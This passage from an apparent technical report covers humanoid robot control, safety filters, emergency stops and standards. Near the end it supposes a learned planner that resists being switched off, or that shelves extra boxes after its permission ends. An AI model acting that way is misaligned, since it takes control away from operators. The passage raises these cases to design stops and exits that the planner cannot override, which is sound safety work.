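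The researchers supplemented these recordings with 22 hours of human demonstrations, which they converted into joint positions for the G1. These movements had not passed through SONIC, and Qin and colleagues caution that the conversion doesn't show that a robot could perform them without losing its balance.

Adding the human data still improved results. With 30 robot demonstrations per task, the robot succeeded in 48.8 percent of 80 trials across four tasks, and with the human data added, it succeeded in 73.8 percent. A model trained on 100 robot demonstrations per task, without the human data, reached 65 percent. The gain over 30 demonstrations alone is unlikely to be due to chance, but the lead over the 100-demonstration model could be. The human data included about 150 demonstrations for each of these four tasks, so the result doesn't show that unrelated human movement would help as much.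 All three versions finished their training on demonstrations recorded through SONIC.

In the original Helix, the planner depended on the layer below it even more directly. Figure trained Systems 1 and 2 together, so errors in System 1's actions also changed System 2. The company also added a time offset between their inputs to match the delay on the real robot. System 2 therefore learned to produce latent goals suited to that System 1 and that delay.

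Figure says that separating the two systems lets its engineers improve each one independently. That may be true of their design, but a new System 1 could not be expected to interpret the old latent goals correctly without further training. The design could then have the same problem Hartley criticized in subsumption, that a change in one layer forces changes in the others.

Gu and colleagues found that withholding information from a robot control model did more harm when the model had been trained with it. Their model generates actions in three stages, and each stage passes a record of its plan to the next. When they removed this record during both training and use, the score on a box-carrying task fell from 86.7 to 50 percent. When they removed it only during use, the robot made unsafe movements and they ended the tests.

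### One network for the whole body

HAF-VLA also uses the main alternative to a stack of separate models, which is to have one network produce the commands for the entire body. Its first stage generates the walking and head commands, its second adds the waist, and its third adds the arms and hands. Later stages can revise earlier commands. The researchers chose this order because a robot that stops in the wrong place has to compensate with its upper body, which makes its movements less precise and less stable.

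Gu and colleagues built HAF-VLA on π0.5, an existing vision-language-action model that generates all the commands in one stage. Over six tasks, with ten runs per task, HAF-VLA earned an average of 68.3 percent of the available points, compared with 53.3 percent for π0.5. In the box-carrying test, HAF-VLA scored 86.7 percent with its normal order, 73.3 percent when it generated every command at every stage, and 60 percent when it started with the arms. Each of those scores comes from only ten runs, so the size of the differences is uncertain. Still, they suggest that a single network can keep some of the benefit of layering if it plans the legs before the arms.

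The network doesn't output motor torques and still leaves balance to other software. Separate controllers, trained by reinforcement learning, handle walking, waist movement and kneeling, while position controllers move the arms. HAF-VLA takes about 0.12 seconds to produce a set of actions, and the robot executes 40 of them before the next calculation. For both HAF-VLA and WB-WAM, "one network" means one network above the balance controllers.

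### Finding the layer that caused a fault

If the warehouse robot drops a box on someone's foot, an investigator will want to know whether it misunderstood the instruction, chose a bad movement or failed to carry out a good one. Kadam and Parsa (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Models*, survey designs that make this easier or harder. In a hierarchical design, a high-level policy chooses an intermediate goal z, and a low-level policy chooses the actions A:

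z ~ π_high(z | I, ℓ), then A ~ π_low(A | I, q, z)

Here π is a policy, I the camera images, ℓ the instruction and q the state of the robot's body. The second step doesn't take ℓ as an input, so the instruction can affect the movement only through z. If z is a sentence or a path drawn on an image, an investigator can read everything the low-level policy received from the instruction. The investigator can also record a latent goal, such as the one Helix uses, but can't read it directly.

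A robot may not have followed its goal even if the goal is readable, because the low-level policy also depends on the images and the body, so the investigator needs to compare the goal with how the robot moved.

In the incident with the man in black, a readable record let Chen and colleagues identify the late 0.3 m command, time it against the spoken request and trace the delay to the model still interpreting the speech. But their system hadn't kept the planner's reasoning, so the record can't show whether that reasoning covered how the man might react to being approached.

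A single network can also leave a record that people can interpret. HAF-VLA's outputs include forward speed, waist position and the choice between walking and kneeling. After a collision, an investigator could check whether the network had commanded too high a speed or a lower controller had failed to follow a reasonable command. It would be harder to tell whether an excessive speed came from misinterpreting the scene or the instruction, because the same network processes both.

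Helix 02 has more layers than HAF-VLA, but its latent goals are harder to interpret than HAF-VLA's commands. An investigator could still compare System 1's joint targets with the measured joint positions to see whether System 0 had followed them. System 0's own decisions would be harder to explain. Figure says that this network replaced 109,504 lines of hand-written code, which an engineer could have read. Traceability depends more on whether the signals between layers have a checkable meaning and whether the robot records them, including any changes made by the connecting software, than on the number of layers.

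Separate layers are easier to test, because engineers can give a balance controller difficult joint targets without involving a language model. But the whole robot can still fail when its parts test well. Chen and colleagues' G1 passed 92 percent of trials that tested a single capability, 72 percent of those that combined capabilities and 63.3 percent of complete tasks. If two capabilities each work 92 percent of the time and fail independently, both should work in about 85 percent of trials. The lower observed rate suggests that combining capabilities introduced additional failures, although some trials involved more than two actions. Chen and colleagues suspect that the problems arise when the robot moves from one action to the next or interrupts an action already under way, and tests of a single layer wouldn't cover either case.

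## Safety filters that correct a planner's commands

A safety filter is an automatic layer that checks each command against the robot's current situation and changes the command only as much as needed to keep the robot within a set of safe states. The software checks on Chen and colleagues' humanoid did not stop it from stepping towards the man in black. A safety filter would at least have taken into account how far away he was.

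Such a layer matters because nobody can verify the planner, which would mean proving that it keeps the robot within stated limits from every state in some range. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) treats fully verifying realistic systems with learned components as out of reach for now, and recommends adding a layer that enforces limits while the system runs. Engineers then have to verify only that layer, which can be very small.

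### Switching to a simpler controller

The Simplex architecture, which dates from the 1990s, replaces the planner entirely when the system is close to danger. *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes its three parts. A complex, unverified controller does the ordinary work. A safety controller is simple enough for engineers to verify formally. A decision module monitors the system and switches to the safety controller before the system reaches a state from which that controller could not recover it.

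In the warehouse, the complex controller would be the planner with its learned skills, and the safety controller might only stop the robot and keep it standing. While the robot is inside the recoverable region, the planner can issue any command. A bad command makes the safety controller take over sooner, which delays the work somewhat.

The guarantee holds only if the safety controller and the decision module run correctly, so a crash of their shared computer could break the guarantee. Legged robots add a difficulty because their safety controller has to keep them balanced. If the balance controller is a network like Helix 02's System 0, it is too complex to verify in the usual way.

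*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes a way around this. While the planner runs, the software keeps simulating what the backup controller would do from the current state, and it can revert at any time to the last trajectory it found safe. In *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) used runtime checks for the same purpose and proved that the arrangement prevents collisions in groups of F-16 aircraft, even though the neural networks flying them sometimes give unsafe commands.

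Switching still either passes the planner's command unchanged or replaces it entirely. A robot that stops completely whenever a colleague walks past will not clear forty boxes before the truck leaves.

### The barrier condition

A control barrier function allows a more gradual correction. The designer chooses a function h of the robot's state x that is positive when the robot is safe, zero at the limit and negative beyond it. The safe set is every state with h(x) ≥ 0. If the warehouse robot must stay 0.5 m from people and d is its distance to the nearest one, then

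h(x) = d − 0.5

The filter permits only commands that satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

where α is a positive constant. The spare distance h may shrink, but more slowly the less of it remains. At the limit, where h = 0, the condition forbids any further approach. A robot that starts inside the safe set and always satisfies the condition therefore never leaves it.

Among the permitted commands, the filter picks the one nearest to the planner's request:

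u_safe = the u that minimises ‖u − u_requested‖², subject to dh/dt ≥ −αh(x)

If the request already satisfies the condition, the filter passes it on unchanged.

Suppose the person stands still, α is 2 per second, and the planner commands the robot to walk straight towards them at 1.5 m/s. The distance then shrinks at the robot's speed v, so dh/dt = −v and the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.5). At a distance of 1.25 m or more, the filter allows the full 1.5 m/s. At 1.0 m it allows 1.0 m/s, and at 0.6 m it allows 0.2 m/s.

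The filter limits only movement towards the person. If the planner commands 1.5 m/s at 45 degrees to the line from the robot to the person, the robot would approach at 1.06 m/s and move sideways at the same speed. At 0.6 m from the person, the filter cuts the approach speed to 0.2 m/s and leaves the sideways speed unchanged, so the robot moves around the person. This is useful, but it takes the robot off its planned path.

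The condition allows h to be a quantity other than distance, such as how many degrees a knee motor is below its temperature limit.

### Braking and delay

The speed limits assume that the robot can change speed instantly. If it can brake at no more than a = 3 m/s², it needs v²/2a = 0.375 m to stop from 1.5 m/s. With α = 2, the filter begins to slow the robot at 1.25 m and requires a deceleration of αv = 3 m/s², the robot's maximum. With α = 5, the filter would not begin until 0.8 m, and even full braking from there would bring the robot to 0.425 m, closer than the limit allows. A larger α leaves the planner's commands unchanged for longer, but α must be small enough that the robot can brake as hard as the filter requires.

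With a delay of 0.25 s between measuring the distance and braking, the robot covers another 0.375 m, which doubles its stopping distance to 0.75 m. If the filter commanded full braking at 1.25 m, the robot would stop exactly 0.5 m from the person. But the filter brakes less hard as the permitted speed falls, and it calculates that speed from a distance measured 0.25 s earlier, so the robot would come within about 0.47 m of the person.

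Three centimetres may not matter here, but the proof no longer holds. The designer can restore the proof by using the robot's recent commands to predict where it will be in 0.25 s, then applying the condition to the predicted distance. The robot then starts to slow at 1.625 m.

This prediction accounts for the robot's movement but not the person's. If the person walks towards the robot at 1 m/s, the condition becomes v ≤ 2(d − 0.5) − 1. At 1.0 m the robot cannot advance, and at 0.6 m it must back away at 0.8 m/s or faster. A filter that assumed a stationary person would let it advance at up to 1.0 m/s at 1.0 m and up to 0.2 m/s at 0.6 m.

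### What filters have done on learned robots

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) adds a barrier filter to π0.5, the model that HAF-VLA builds on. A separate vision-language model uses the instruction and the scene to identify the one obstacle most likely to be in the way. A detector finds that obstacle in the camera image, and the software uses depth measurements to locate it in space and fits an ellipsoid around it. The filter then keeps this ellipsoid apart from a second one around the robot's gripper. The filter takes 0.356 ms per step, about 1/47 of the time π0.5 takes.

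The researchers also built SafeLIBERO, a simulated benchmark with 1,600 episodes in which everyday objects stand near the target or in the arm's way. Their filter reduced collisions and raised task success, since a carton that the arm knocks over may hide the object the arm has to pick up.

Wilkinson, Fourney and colleagues (2026), in *VLPSA*, extended protection to the whole arm and any object it holds. They divided the workspace into small cells, marked the occupied ones and computed a smooth function h over all the free space, instead of fitting an ellipsoid to one obstacle. On a real arm, the policy produced new actions 10 times a second and the filter ran 150 times a second, so the filter could respond between the policy's decisions if a person reached in.

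*Multi-Link Safety Filtering for VLA Policies Around Moving Hazards* (Agarwal, 2026) guarded the gripper, wrist and forearm and tracked a moving obstacle. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (Huang, Chang and colleagues, 2026) used a filter like Hu and colleagues' on a real arm, with an obstacle on the direct path to the goal in every run.

| Test, all with π0.5 | Collisions without filter | Collisions with filter | Task success without filter | Task success with filter |
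|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hu and colleagues, simulation | 82.9% | 31.1% | 57.8% | 67.5% |
| Wilkinson and colleagues, simulation | 76.9% | 8.8% | 49.1% | 55.5% |
| Agarwal, simulated moving obstacles | 65.6% | 27.3% | 62.9% | 61.4% |
| Huang and colleagues, sponge into basket | 100% | 0% | 30% | 5% |
| Huang and colleagues, closing a drawer | 100% | 0% | 45% | 5% |

The rows aren't directly comparable. Agarwal, for example, counts a collision when the obstacle moves by more than a millimetre, even if the arm never touched it. Collisions with recorded contact fell from 53.9 to 13.2 percent. A small physical arm touched the hazard in 11 of 16 runs without the filter and 3 of 16 with it, while the number of completed tasks fell from 13 to 11.

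Wilkinson and colleagues provide a fairer comparison by running Hu and colleagues' filter again under their own rules. Their whole-arm filter had a third as many collisions as the older filter, but it completed 55.5 percent of tasks, compared with 68.1 percent. The share of episodes that were both successful and free of collisions was about the same, at 52.1 and 54.4 percent, so much of the reduction in collisions came in episodes where the robot failed to complete the task. In the group of tasks that varied the object to pick up, the whole-arm filter lowered success from 49.5 percent with no filter to 39 percent.

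Huang and colleagues' results show most clearly how a filter can reduce task completion. Without a filter, π0.5 finished 15 of 40 runs and hit the obstacle in all of them. With the filter, it hit nothing but finished only two. Their second model, GR00T N1.5, did no worse on the sponge task with the filter, but its success rate on the drawer task fell from 70 to 40 percent. They attribute this to the filter pushing the arm into positions that are rare in the training data, where the policy's next commands are unreliable. Hu and colleagues had noticed the same problem when their filter lifted the arm higher than was typical in the policy's training.

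More varied training recovers most of the loss. Huang and colleagues kept the number of demonstrations fixed but had people complete the tasks along curved and offset paths, with no obstacle in the way. With the filter on, π0.5 then succeeded in 65 percent of sponge runs and 75 percent of drawer runs. Demonstrations of people steering around obstacles raised these rates to 75 and 90 percent. Without the filter, these policies still collided in 20 to 35 percent of sponge runs, and in 50 to 65 percent when the obstacles were unfamiliar.

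A safety filter makes a robot's distance from obstacles more predictable, because an inspector can state in advance how close the robot should come. The filter can also make the rest of the robot's behaviour less predictable, because its corrections put the robot in situations not covered in the policy's training. Testing the policy and the filter separately would miss this second effect.

### Where the guarantee fails

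Hu and colleagues prove that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the software has identified the right obstacle and enclosed it completely. Collisions still occurred in 31 percent of their episodes. They blame perception errors and the filter's limited coverage: it guards only the gripper, so the rest of the arm can still hit things.

Agarwal tested how much a filter's performance depends on perception in one set of simulated runs where the obstacle moved 300 mm from its starting place. The collision rate was 46 percent without a filter and 22.4 percent with one that tracked the obstacle by camera. The rate was still 18.4 percent when the simulator gave the filter the obstacle's exact shape and movement, so better cameras would have prevented only a small part of the remaining collisions.

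In 6 of the 624 episodes in that set, the vision-language model gave a plausible but wrong name, and the filter protected the wrong object. The average collision rate did not reveal these errors. They matter because the filter's condition could have held throughout while applying to an object that was never in danger.

Errors in the model of the robot also weaken the guarantee. Agarwal's filter predicts how the forearm will move when the gripper does, but the simulated arm can reach the same position by moving its joints in other ways. Wilkinson and colleagues note that a held object may slip in the gripper, so that part of it sticks out of the space the filter protects. A walking robot told to stand still may have to take one more step to stay upright, and the simple speed equation leaves that step out.

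If a ball approaches faster than the arm can move away, no command within the motors' range satisfies the condition. The warehouse robot has the same problem if it has to back away at 0.8 m/s and there is a shelf behind it. The designer must decide in advance what the robot does when no permitted command is left. Agarwal's current version executes the planner's original command and logs the event, so the filter gives no protection in these cases. He lists safe fallback behaviours as future work. A Simplex-style backup controller could provide one, though simply stopping the robot doesn't help much when something is still approaching.

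Finally, a robot has to touch things to do its job, so designers make exceptions to the filter. Wilkinson and colleagues remove the target object and its destination from the map of obstacles. *ProbeAct* (2026), which uses barriers to keep an arm away from places where it has repeatedly failed, switches its filter off while the arm grasps and carries. These exceptions are sensible, but they depend on the task. If the planner picks the wrong object, a filter that exempts the planner's target will not stop the robot from grasping it.

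*LEASH* (2026) tests a safety layer on robots controlled by general-purpose models such as GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon, using 3,312 simulated runs and a physical arm. GPT-6 Luna had moved the arm unpredictably in preliminary trials, so the researchers left that model out of the physical tests to protect the robot and its operators, rather than relying on the software layer alone.

### Hazards that distances do not capture

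A household robot could hand a cup of hot coffee to a toddler slowly and without bumping into anything. A filter that kept the gripper 0.5 m from every person would prevent this, but it would also prevent every other handover. If the designer makes an exception for handovers, the filter cannot distinguish coffee from water or a toddler from a parent. Similarly, a warehouse robot can stack boxes in front of a fire exit without coming near anyone.

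A system can still learn a barrier function for some hazards of this kind if it has enough examples. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) trains one on camera images so that a robot arm can move a bag without spilling it. With no filter, the arm always lifted the bag and spilled it. With a filter that switched to a backup, the arm lifted the bag least but could move it very little along the table, which is the usual drawback of switching. Learning from examples is probably harder for injuries caused by ordinary objects, because they can happen in many different ways, while spills look much the same each time.

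Google DeepMind's robotics team has therefore turned to models that already encode some knowledge of the world. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) introduced ASIMOV, a set of tests of whether a model can identify undesirable actions. It also tested "constitutions", which are plain-language rules of safe behaviour placed at the start of the model's prompt. Automatically revising one constitution raised the model's agreement with the benchmark from 68.7 to 80.6 percent. The model still got about one case in five wrong, an error rate that would be too high for a barrier filter to count as a safeguard.

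Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, present a second version, ASIMOV-2.0, with three parts:

- 319 written scenarios based on injury reports from American hospitals. The model must say which injury is likely, how severe it would be and whether a proposed action would help.
- 164 images, each with a rule about the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 20 kg. The model must point to objects that it can handle without breaking the rule.
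- 287 generated videos in which a situation becomes dangerous. The model must identify the risk and the last moment at which a robot could have prevented the injury.

On the written scenarios, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 averaged 92.3 percent accuracy in naming the likely injury, but the best score for judging the effect of an action was 74 percent. On the images, the models broke the rule in 38.6 to 75 percent of cases, most often when it concerned the shape or type of the gripper. Newer models may well do better. Still, these results are a reason not to judge a robot by a written test, because the models were weakest when they had to connect a rule to a particular body and scene.

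Gemini 2.5 Pro placed the last chance to intervene within half a second of the human judgement in 56 percent of the videos and was further off in the rest. The warehouse robot in the braking example travels 0.75 m in half a second, which is its whole stopping distance. Smaller models, which could run faster and on the robot itself, generally scored lower. Language models are therefore poorly suited to doing the filter's job, although the filter is no better suited to doing theirs.

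*Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) describes combining high-level reasoning about the meaning of a situation with low-level safety systems such as collision avoidance. The two layers can also exchange information. For example, if a model identifies that a cup is hot and that a child is in the room, it could give the filter a new barrier that keeps the cup at least a metre from the child. The filter can enforce that distance many times a second without any information about the reason for it, but it cannot detect when the model has failed to supply a barrier that is needed.

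The latest version of the benchmark, ASIMOV-Agentic, tests the model's decisions as it directs a robot. Google DeepMind (2026) announced it in July with the Gemini Robotics 2 models, as a test of how an agent coordinates safety measures and resolves uncertainty. According to the newsletter article *gemini robotics er 2 explained*, it checks whether the model refuses unsafe calls to the software that moves the robot and asks a person for clarification when it should. Unlike a barrier filter, a robot that can ask questions can check with the parent when it is unsure whether a cup is hot, provided that it is uncertain in the right cases.

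*ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing deployed robots, calls the benchmark necessary but insufficient, because the benchmark tests a model's behaviour and doesn't certify a whole system or settle what a given robot may do at a given site. Even if the model scored well, a warehouse manager would still have to decide what the robot may do in the warehouse, and someone would have to tell it which door is the fire exit.

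## Stopping a robot that falls when its power is cut

Cutting a machine's power is the usual last resort of oversight because it works whatever the software is doing. It is usually safe with a robot arm bolted to the floor. According to OSHA, the American workplace safety agency, one advantage of electric robots is that people can power them down faster and more safely than hydraulic or pneumatic ones.

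The warehouse robot is dynamically stable, meaning it stays upright only while its controller is actively balancing it. Cutting the power stops the planner, but it also stops the ankle motors. Fixed arms often have brakes that lock the joints when the power is cut, but these wouldn't help much here because a humanoid with locked joints still topples, as a rigid body.

### The energy of a fall

An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has a stored energy of

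E = mgh = 80 × 9.81 × 0.9 ≈ 706 J

An 80 kg robot with its centre of mass 0.9 m above the floor has about 710 J of potential energy, as much as a 10 kg box at a height of 7.2 m. After a fall, the robot's centre of mass is still perhaps 0.1 m above the floor, so the fall releases about 630 J. The same robot walking at 1.5 m/s has only 90 J of kinetic energy. Cutting its power to prevent a collision could therefore replace a 90 J hazard with one seven times as large.

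If the robot topples like a uniform rod 1.8 m long, its head hits the floor at √(3gL), or about 7.3 m/s. In the pendulum model of balance, a standing robot that leans by one degree takes about 1.6 s to fall, while one walking at 1.5 m/s takes about 0.6 s. A worker a metre away might get clear of the standing robot but probably not of the walking one. A heavier robot falls with more energy. For Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg, this would be about 1,140 J if its centre of mass were also 0.9 m above the floor.

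The energy of a fall is only a rough guide to injury, which also depends on which part of the robot hits which part of the person. Still, Michele Silva of the safety engineering firm Reynolds & Moore warned in a Wall Street Journal report, republished by Mint, that a humanoid without power "can fall over and crush you". Makers told the newspaper that they knew of no case in which a humanoid had seriously hurt or killed someone, but so few humanoids work close to people that this is weak reassurance. For example, Agility's robots at one car-parts factory work inside a Plexiglas cage.

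### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, a standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories:

- Category 0 removes power from the motors immediately.
- Category 1 brings the machine to a controlled stop and then removes the power.
- Category 2 brings the machine to a controlled stop and leaves the power on.

Suppose the warehouse robot is carrying a box towards the truck when a worker in its path hits the emergency stop. In a category 0 stop, the robot and the box fall, probably towards the worker, because they were already moving that way.

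The effect of a category 1 stop depends on when the machine counts as stopped. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories* describes removing the power once the robot has stopped moving, in which case the warehouse robot would halt, stand for a moment and then fall over. wenglor's *Stop Category* describes removing the power after the machine has reached a safe state, which for a humanoid has to be a posture it can hold without power, such as sitting or kneeling.

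A category 2 stop leaves the robot standing, but wenglor notes that designers may not use this category to shut a machine down in the event of danger. One reason is that a "stopped" humanoid is still correcting its balance and may take a step if someone bumps it. The battery also limits how long the robot can stand. If a full charge lasts 90 minutes, as on Digit 5, a robot with 16 percent left has about 14 minutes at its working rate of power use, perhaps longer if standing takes less power. When the battery runs out, the robot undergoes an unplanned category 0 stop.

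A category 1 stop that ends in a kneel therefore seems the best choice for the warehouse robot's emergency button, though Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* explains that designers have to base the choice on a risk assessment. The main drawback is the time the robot takes to kneel. Two seconds would be a long wait for someone whose hand is caught between the gripper and a shelf. A designer could cut power to the gripper at once and keep the legs powered, if the balance controller can handle the sudden change in the arms.

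According to Kollmorgen's *Stop and emergency stop function*, a category 0 stop must take priority over the others. If the robot had buttons for both kinds of stop, a frightened bystander who pressed the category 0 button by mistake during the kneel would drop the robot from whatever height it had reached. If its centre of mass were already down to 0.5 m, the fall would release at most 390 J.

Once a robot has fallen, leaving its power on becomes hazardous. Mint's *All alone with a robot* describes a humanoid at the 2026 World Robot Conference in Beijing that lost its remote connection during a demonstration, collapsed on its back and began to jerk as if having a seizure. Staff had to pin it down to switch it off. The column gives no cause, but a balance controller that kept making corrections while the robot lay on its back could produce movements like these. A robot should keep its power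 while it is upright and lose it promptly after a fall, so the stop function needs to detect reliably whether the robot has fallen.

### What makers have built

Current designs are meant to prevent the fall, make it less harmful, or remove the need to balance. Most public information about them comes from the companies offering them.

Neura Robotics' two-legged robot, 4NE1, weighs 176 pounds, almost exactly as much as the warehouse robot. Neura's founder, David Reger, told the Wall Street Journal that if a knee joint stops responding, the robot first tries to recover its balance and, if it can't, collapses onto itself like a building in a controlled demolition. Folding up brings the robot down near its feet instead of up to 1.8 m away, but does not reduce the energy of the fall.

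The robot could also fold slowly without power. An electric motor resists being turned when its windings are connected to each other, and the resistance grows with speed, so suitable motors could let the legs sink instead of giving way. This would protect the robot if its battery died, though the body could still tip over on the way down.

According to TecnoAndroid's *Digit 5 di Agility Robotics si accovaccia per evitare gli urti*, Agility's Digit 5 robot moves aside or stands still when it detects a person at a distance, and can squat into a seated position when someone comes very close. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, presents this as an alternative to a robot that switches off and has to be restarted. A seated robot wouldn't fall nearly as far, so cutting its power becomes a reasonable option again. But the squat depends on the robot detecting the person, and there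 is little independent evidence of how well it works because customers only get early access in the first half of 2027.

Dexmate avoids legs altogether. Its robots have long arms on a wheeled base, which also holds the battery and electronics, and co-founder Yuzhe Qin says of the design, "It will not fall." That is a fair description of a low robot standing still, but a load changes the calculation. Take an 80 kg wheeled robot with its centre of mass 0.5 m up and its front wheels 0.3 m ahead of that point. If it holds a 20 kg box 0.7 m forward and 1.5 m up, the combined centre of mass is 0.7 m high and only 0.16 m behind the wheels. The robot begins to tip forward if it brakes harder than

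a = 9.81 × 0.16/0.7 ≈ 2.2 m/s²

An emergency stop at 3 m/s² would exceed this. A wheeled base makes it safe to cut power to a robot at rest, but the designer still has to limit how hard the robot brakes while carrying a raised load.

Makers are also adding separate computers for safety. Nvidia's Halos for Robotics, which Digit 5 uses, runs on a computing module with a processor reserved for safety tasks, according to Computertrends' *Nvidia vyvíjí bezpečnostní systém pro provoz AI robotů*. Its software isolates safety calculations from ordinary control and checks for hardware faults. Earlier Digits relied partly on sensors placed around the workspace, whereas Digit 5 carries its safety sensors with it. In its announcement, Nvidia said that it and Digit's maker would check Digit against safety standards before final certification by a third party.

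A separate safety computer can keep running if the planner crashes. But if it can only cut the power, using it will make the robot fall. To make the robot kneel instead, the safety computer has to use the robot's balance controller or have its own.

### Rules for robots that have to balance

The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) has not yet published a safety standard for industrial robots of this kind. Its existing standards each leave a gap:

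- ISO 10218 covers industrial robots. The 2025 edition of its first part treats the robot as an incomplete machine and excludes consumer products and service robots in places open to the public, according to ISO (2025). The proposal for a new standard, in BSI's *ISO/NP 25785-1*, adds that ISO 10218 does not address the risks of a robot that moves around.
- ISO 13482 covers service robots but not industrial workplaces.
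- ISO 3691-4 covers driverless industrial trucks and excludes robots that have to balance.

The new draft standard, ISO 25785-1, covers robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power. It includes two-legged, four-legged and balancing wheeled robots, but only in workplaces that exclude or restrict the public. It does not cover robots whose speed and direction a person controls entirely. A second part will cover fitting the robots into a particular site.

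The draft would cover the warehouse robot but not the best-known mishaps. These include the collapse in Beijing and two incidents mentioned by the Wall Street Journal, in which one humanoid danced uncontrollably in a restaurant and another kicked a small child during a performance in China. All three happened in front of the public. For robots outside industry, the draft points to standards such as ISO 13482, but Prather argues in *The Future of Humanoid Standards* that current standards overlook dynamic stability.

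Carole Franklin, who directs standards development at the American trade association A3, told ZDNet Korea that ISO approved the project in May 2025 on a 36-month schedule, with publication planned for about May 2028. More than 120 experts from 17 countries are taking part. The document was still a committee draft in mid-2026. The next version needs approval from at least 75 percent of the national bodies that vote, and a final draft must then pass a second vote (ISO, 2026). Robot makers have a large part in the work. Tech Briefs' *Safety in Motion* lists people from Agility and Boston Dynamics among the leaders of the American delegation, with the project leader coming from Agility. These companies know the failure modes better than anyone, but the standard could also delay their products.

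European law will apply sooner, because the EU Machinery Regulation takes effect on 20 January 2027, replacing a directive from 2006 (EUROGIP, *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, 2026). Machines that reach the EU market before that date follow the old directive (Baker McKenzie, 2025). The Digital Omnibus on AI, in force since 27 July 2026, amended the Regulation to align it with the EU's AI Act, but a later briefing for the Northern Ireland Assembly still gives the January start date.

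The Regulation keeps the directive's basic rules on stopping. An interruption of the power supply must not lead to a dangerous situation, and an emergency stop must end the hazardous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Where necessary, the stop must also trigger or permit protective movements, which could include kneeling. The rules don't prescribe a stop category, but a humanoid that falls on people when its battery fails would be unlikely to meet them.

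For at least 16 months, manufacturers will have to meet the Regulation without the ISO standard. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises that they must carry out risk assessments even where no harmonised standard exists, using current technical standards and considering the state of science and technology. In China, the industry ministry published a draft guideline in August 2026 that proposes at least 100 key humanoid standards by 2028, including some on safety (Xinhua, *China proposes formulating at least 100 key standards for humanoid robots*, 2026).

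### The stop depends on the balance controller

An operator who distrusts all the software on a fixed arm can bypass it by cutting the power, but a standing humanoid would fall, so the operator needs its low-level controller to keep working for another few seconds. That controller is therefore part of the safety system, and someone has to show that it is reliable enough.

ISO 13849, one of the standards that Nvidia names for Digit, grades safety functions by how often they fail dangerously. Its second-highest grade requires fewer than one such failure per million hours. A hundred robots each working 20 hours a day run for a total of 2,000 hours daily, so at that limit the fleet would have one dangerous failure about every 500 days. If dangerous failures occurred once per thousand hours instead, the fleet would have two a day.

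Testing alone is a slow way to demonstrate the better figure. To be 95 percent confident that the failure rate is below one in a million hours, engineers need about three million hours without a failure, which would take the same fleet more than four years. If the balance controller is a neural network, such as Helix 02's System 0, retraining it could invalidate much of that test data. Simulation is faster, but it covers only the faults that engineers thought to simulate.

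A small, separate Simplex-style backup controller that can only make the robot kneel would be easier to assure. Kneeling also needs its own power supply, but it takes little energy. A kilowatt for three seconds is 3 kJ, less than one watt-hour. Even this controller would need working joints and sensors, so people should keep their distance from a robot that is kneeling because of a fault.

The stop signal should also reach this controller without passing through the planner. Chen and colleagues' humanoid kept approaching the man in black while his request waited for a slow language model. A stop button that used the same route could be delayed too, or have no effect if the planner had crashed. Once the button has started the kneel, the controller should ignore new movement targets until a person resets it. This matters even more if the planner has an incentive to avoid being switched off.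 Engineers can test this by freezing the planner, or making it send conflicting commands, and then pressing the button at different points in the robot's stride.

The two sides can share information and still be independent. Nvidia's Amit Goel told the Wall Street Journal that the safety and functional computers "need to talk to each other often". For example, the planner might supply the weight of the box so that the safety computer can adjust the kneel. But the kneel has to work without that information, because the robot may most need to kneel when the planner has failed.

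Adding stops does not always make a robot safer. In a manufacturing trial described in the University of York's *Handling change during operation*, the most dangerous situations arose during and after emergency states. Conservative safety rules had triggered these states, mostly after harmless human movements. A humanoid that knelt whenever anyone walked past would block the aisle and tempt workers to come close and restart it.

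Restarting a robot can also be dangerous. OSHA describes an accident in which a worker cleaned a sensor on a robot system that was still in automatic mode. The clean sensor signalled the robot to resume, and it struck the worker. A kneeling humanoid should also not stand up just because its camera no longer detects anyone.

### When permission ends halfway through a task

An operator may also want to stop a robot that has no fault and is endangering nobody, for example because the boxes belong to another customer or the manager has learned that the truck isn't coming. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, distinguishes this withdrawal of authority from a fault or a hazard, because an action can be safe and still be unauthorised. Stopping a physical action midway can itself create a risk, so the designer has to define exit states, the conditions in which the robot may end up after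 it loses permission to act.

For the warehouse robot, a suitable exit depends on the moment:

| When permission ends | If the robot freezes and keeps balancing | An exit that a manager could approve in advance |
|---|---|---|
| Walking empty-handed | It blocks the aisle | Step aside and kneel |
| Carrying a box | The load keeps heating its warm knee | Put the box on the floor, then kneel |
| Sliding a box onto a high shelf | The box may fall if the grip weakens | Push the box fully onto the shelf, step back and kneel |
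| Standing on the truck's ramp | It must balance on a slope until the battery runs down | Walk off the ramp, then kneel |

The robot at the shelf has to continue the forbidden task briefly to stop safely. This is acceptable if someone has approved that exit and its limits beforehand, such as a maximum of ten seconds and no new boxes. The sequencer, or another simple layer below the planner, should select the exit from a fixed list. If the planner could define a safe finish itself, it could shelve several more boxes on the grounds that the job was nearly done. A hazard must still be able to interrupt the exit. For example, the robot should stop pushing the box if someone walks under the shelf.

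Some factories already have part of such a list. Gill-Lakhowal points to PackML and ISA-88, two industrial standards for controlling machines and batch processes, and to existing fail positions and safety functions. He advises engineers to check whether these cover every action. Engineers can withdraw permission at random points and compare what the robot does with the approved exit plan. He also recommends recording who approved each exit, what authority the robot had throughout, and how quickly the withdrawal reached the motors.

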